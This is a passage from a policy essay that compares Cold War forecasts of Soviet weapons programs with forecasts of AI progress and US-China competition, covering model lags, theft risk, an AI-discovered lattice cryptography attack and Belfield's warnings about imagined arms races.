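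American agencies in the 1950s tended to predict that new Soviet weapons would arrive later than they did, and that large forces would arrive sooner than they did. Only the first half of that pattern fits AI so far. New abilities have come sooner than most people expected, but so has revenue, a rough sign of large-scale use. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July. The Soviet record is a good reason to give wide ranges, but a poor guide to which end is more likely.

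### Copying and inventing

The Soviet bomb of 1949 copied a device that the United States had already exploded, so American analysts could estimate the Soviet timetable from the 31 months their own project took.

Forecasting when a Chinese company will match an existing American model is a similar problem. Past lags are a reasonable guide, and for leading downloadable models they have usually been two to six months. Theft could make the next lag shorter, as espionage shortened Soviet work on the bomb. Lifland and his colleagues think that if an American company built a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China could probably steal the method for training it, and perhaps the model itself.

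Nobody has built that system, so forecasters have no earlier timetable to work from. They are closer to the analysts who tried in February 1954 to predict when the Soviet Union would have a two-stage hydrogen bomb, before Soviet designers had found a workable principle. The AI forecasters' task is harder in one respect, because the United States had already tested such a bomb.

Unlike the atomic bomb, AI also helps to build its successors. An analyst who misjudged the speed of the Soviet bomb program by 10 percent would have been wrong by about three months over 31 months. If each AI model speeds up work on the next, the same misjudgment of today's pace can grow into a much larger error.

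### What outsiders can observe

A Soviet atomic test left debris in the air, but training an AI model gives off little except heat. Cottier and Bye could tell from water vapor and the blurred blades of cooling fans that buildings at Horinger were running, but they could not tell what the computers inside were doing.

A downloadable model reveals far more than debris does, since anyone with enough chips can test it, but only after a company releases it. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Raschka's figures compare only public models, so they are weak evidence of the gap between the best unreleased American and Chinese systems. The American lead could be larger than 93 days, or a Chinese company could also be holding back a stronger model.

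Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead use two substitutes, revenue and how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. Both can reveal progress before a release, but the second depends largely on what companies report about themselves. Stalin would never have let outsiders inspect the Soviet bomb program, but AI companies can let outside evaluators in to check their reports.

Scientists who stop publishing can also reveal a secret program. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed in 1942 that American papers on fission had disappeared, and inferred that the United States was working on a bomb. This sign is less useful now because AI companies keep many ordinary methods secret to protect their business.

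Todd found that the leaders of AI companies, who have investors to impress, had still been only a little too optimistic in their public claims. A reader who allowed six to 18 months for what they promised in six would have done well. These claims needed less discounting than Khrushchev's because customers can try the companies' products, while nobody outside the Soviet Union could count his missiles. Claims about unreleased models are harder to check and deserve more suspicion.

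### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with results that one of its internal models had found. Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a key. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind much of today's encryption, so governments are moving to systems based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

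Three of the papers supported the security of some lattice systems, as The Record (2026) explains in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. The fourth described a new attack that a quantum computer could use to solve certain problems about lattices with extra structure in quasi-polynomial time. This means the time needed grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but much more slowly than the exponential growth that cryptographers rely on.

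In 2024 NIST, the US government's standards agency, adopted two systems based on structured lattices, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, for wide use. It probably would not have done so if it had expected a practical attack on them soon. But in 2025 it also chose a backup for ML-KEM that relies on different mathematics, so it had not ruled out a breakthrough.

Fewer people expected AI to make one. The closest forecasts are about mathematics in general. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd himself had estimated a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027, but in October 2026 he wrote that AI seemed to have solved one the month before. By the time the lattice papers appeared, however, AI had solved hundreds of open problems, and anyone following the news had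 a few months' strategic warning that cryptography might be next.

The attack was therefore a technological surprise about who could find such an attack and how soon, but it did not overturn official plans. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), a panel of experts, found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve but still advised moving to the new systems. NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

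The government learned of this surprise because Anthropic, an American company, announced it and supplied proofs that a computer could check. The government can question an American company or pass laws about it, which it could not do with Stalin's laboratories. But if Anthropic had kept quiet, an intelligence service that watches foreign countries might have learned nothing.

If Chinese companies match American AI abilities within three to seven months, a surprising American announcement also gives rough warning of what Chinese companies will soon be able to do. In 2026, Anthropic expected its model's hacking skills to spread, so it first gave the model to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before the Chinese model GLM-5.3 appeared. Anthropic has an interest in telling this story, but it used its warning better than the White House used its warnings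 about Sputnik.

### Imagined races and real ones

The AI policy researcher Haydn Belfield argues instead that frightened experts can start a race when no rival is racing. He points out that the Americans built the atomic bomb to beat Germany, which had decided against a full program in 1942, and rushed to build ICBMs to close a missile gap that did not exist. In his view, both efforts mainly brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner.

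Writing in 2022, Belfield fears that well-meaning people will believe in an "AGI gap" and campaign for a crash program against China. A program that took the same share of the American economy as the Manhattan Project did at its peak would then have cost about $84 billion a year. He wants good evidence that a rival is running a crash program before anyone starts one in response, and he warns that secrecy can protect a false belief. For example, the Army and Navy were closer to the truth about Soviet missiles, but few people outside the government could have known it.

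Belfield's history gives better evidence for what people believed than for what those beliefs caused. He thinks the missile gap may have brought ICBMs forward by about five years, but Eisenhower had given them top priority in 1955, two years before Sputnik. He also accepts that the scientists of 1939 were arguably right to act on what they knew. The missile gap is still a good example of how a forecast with little evidence can help justify a very large arsenal.

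By contrast, American officials underestimated Soviet progress before the 1949 bomb test, believing they had years when they had months. Belfield's demand for good evidence would not have helped them, because the best evidence of Soviet progress, the calcium from Bitterfeld, was ambiguous. He acknowledges that such underestimates happen. But the 1949 case does not support a sprint either, because the Americans already had the bomb and mainly lost time to prepare.

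Both warnings apply to AI. Chinese companies are close enough behind American ones to be real competitors, but neither the chip figures nor the benchmarks show a Chinese lead. Analysts would need better evidence than the Air Force had in 1957 to claim that China is about to overtake the United States, but they would repeat the mistake about uranium if they assumed that export controls guarantee a lead of several years.

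American companies are already racing one another, whereas Belfield pictured a government starting the race. In 2026, two of them took in money faster than the crash program he imagined would have spent it. Disproving a Chinese lead would not stop them, just as Kennedy kept building missiles after the missile gap had disappeared.

Forecasts of rapid progress can support opposite policies. Gaither's committee used its alarming dates to argue for more missiles, while Lifland and his colleagues use theirs to argue for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A pause makes the estimate of China's position more important, because pausing is riskier with a three-month lead than with a two-year one. Protecting the most advanced models from theft is worthwhile in either case.
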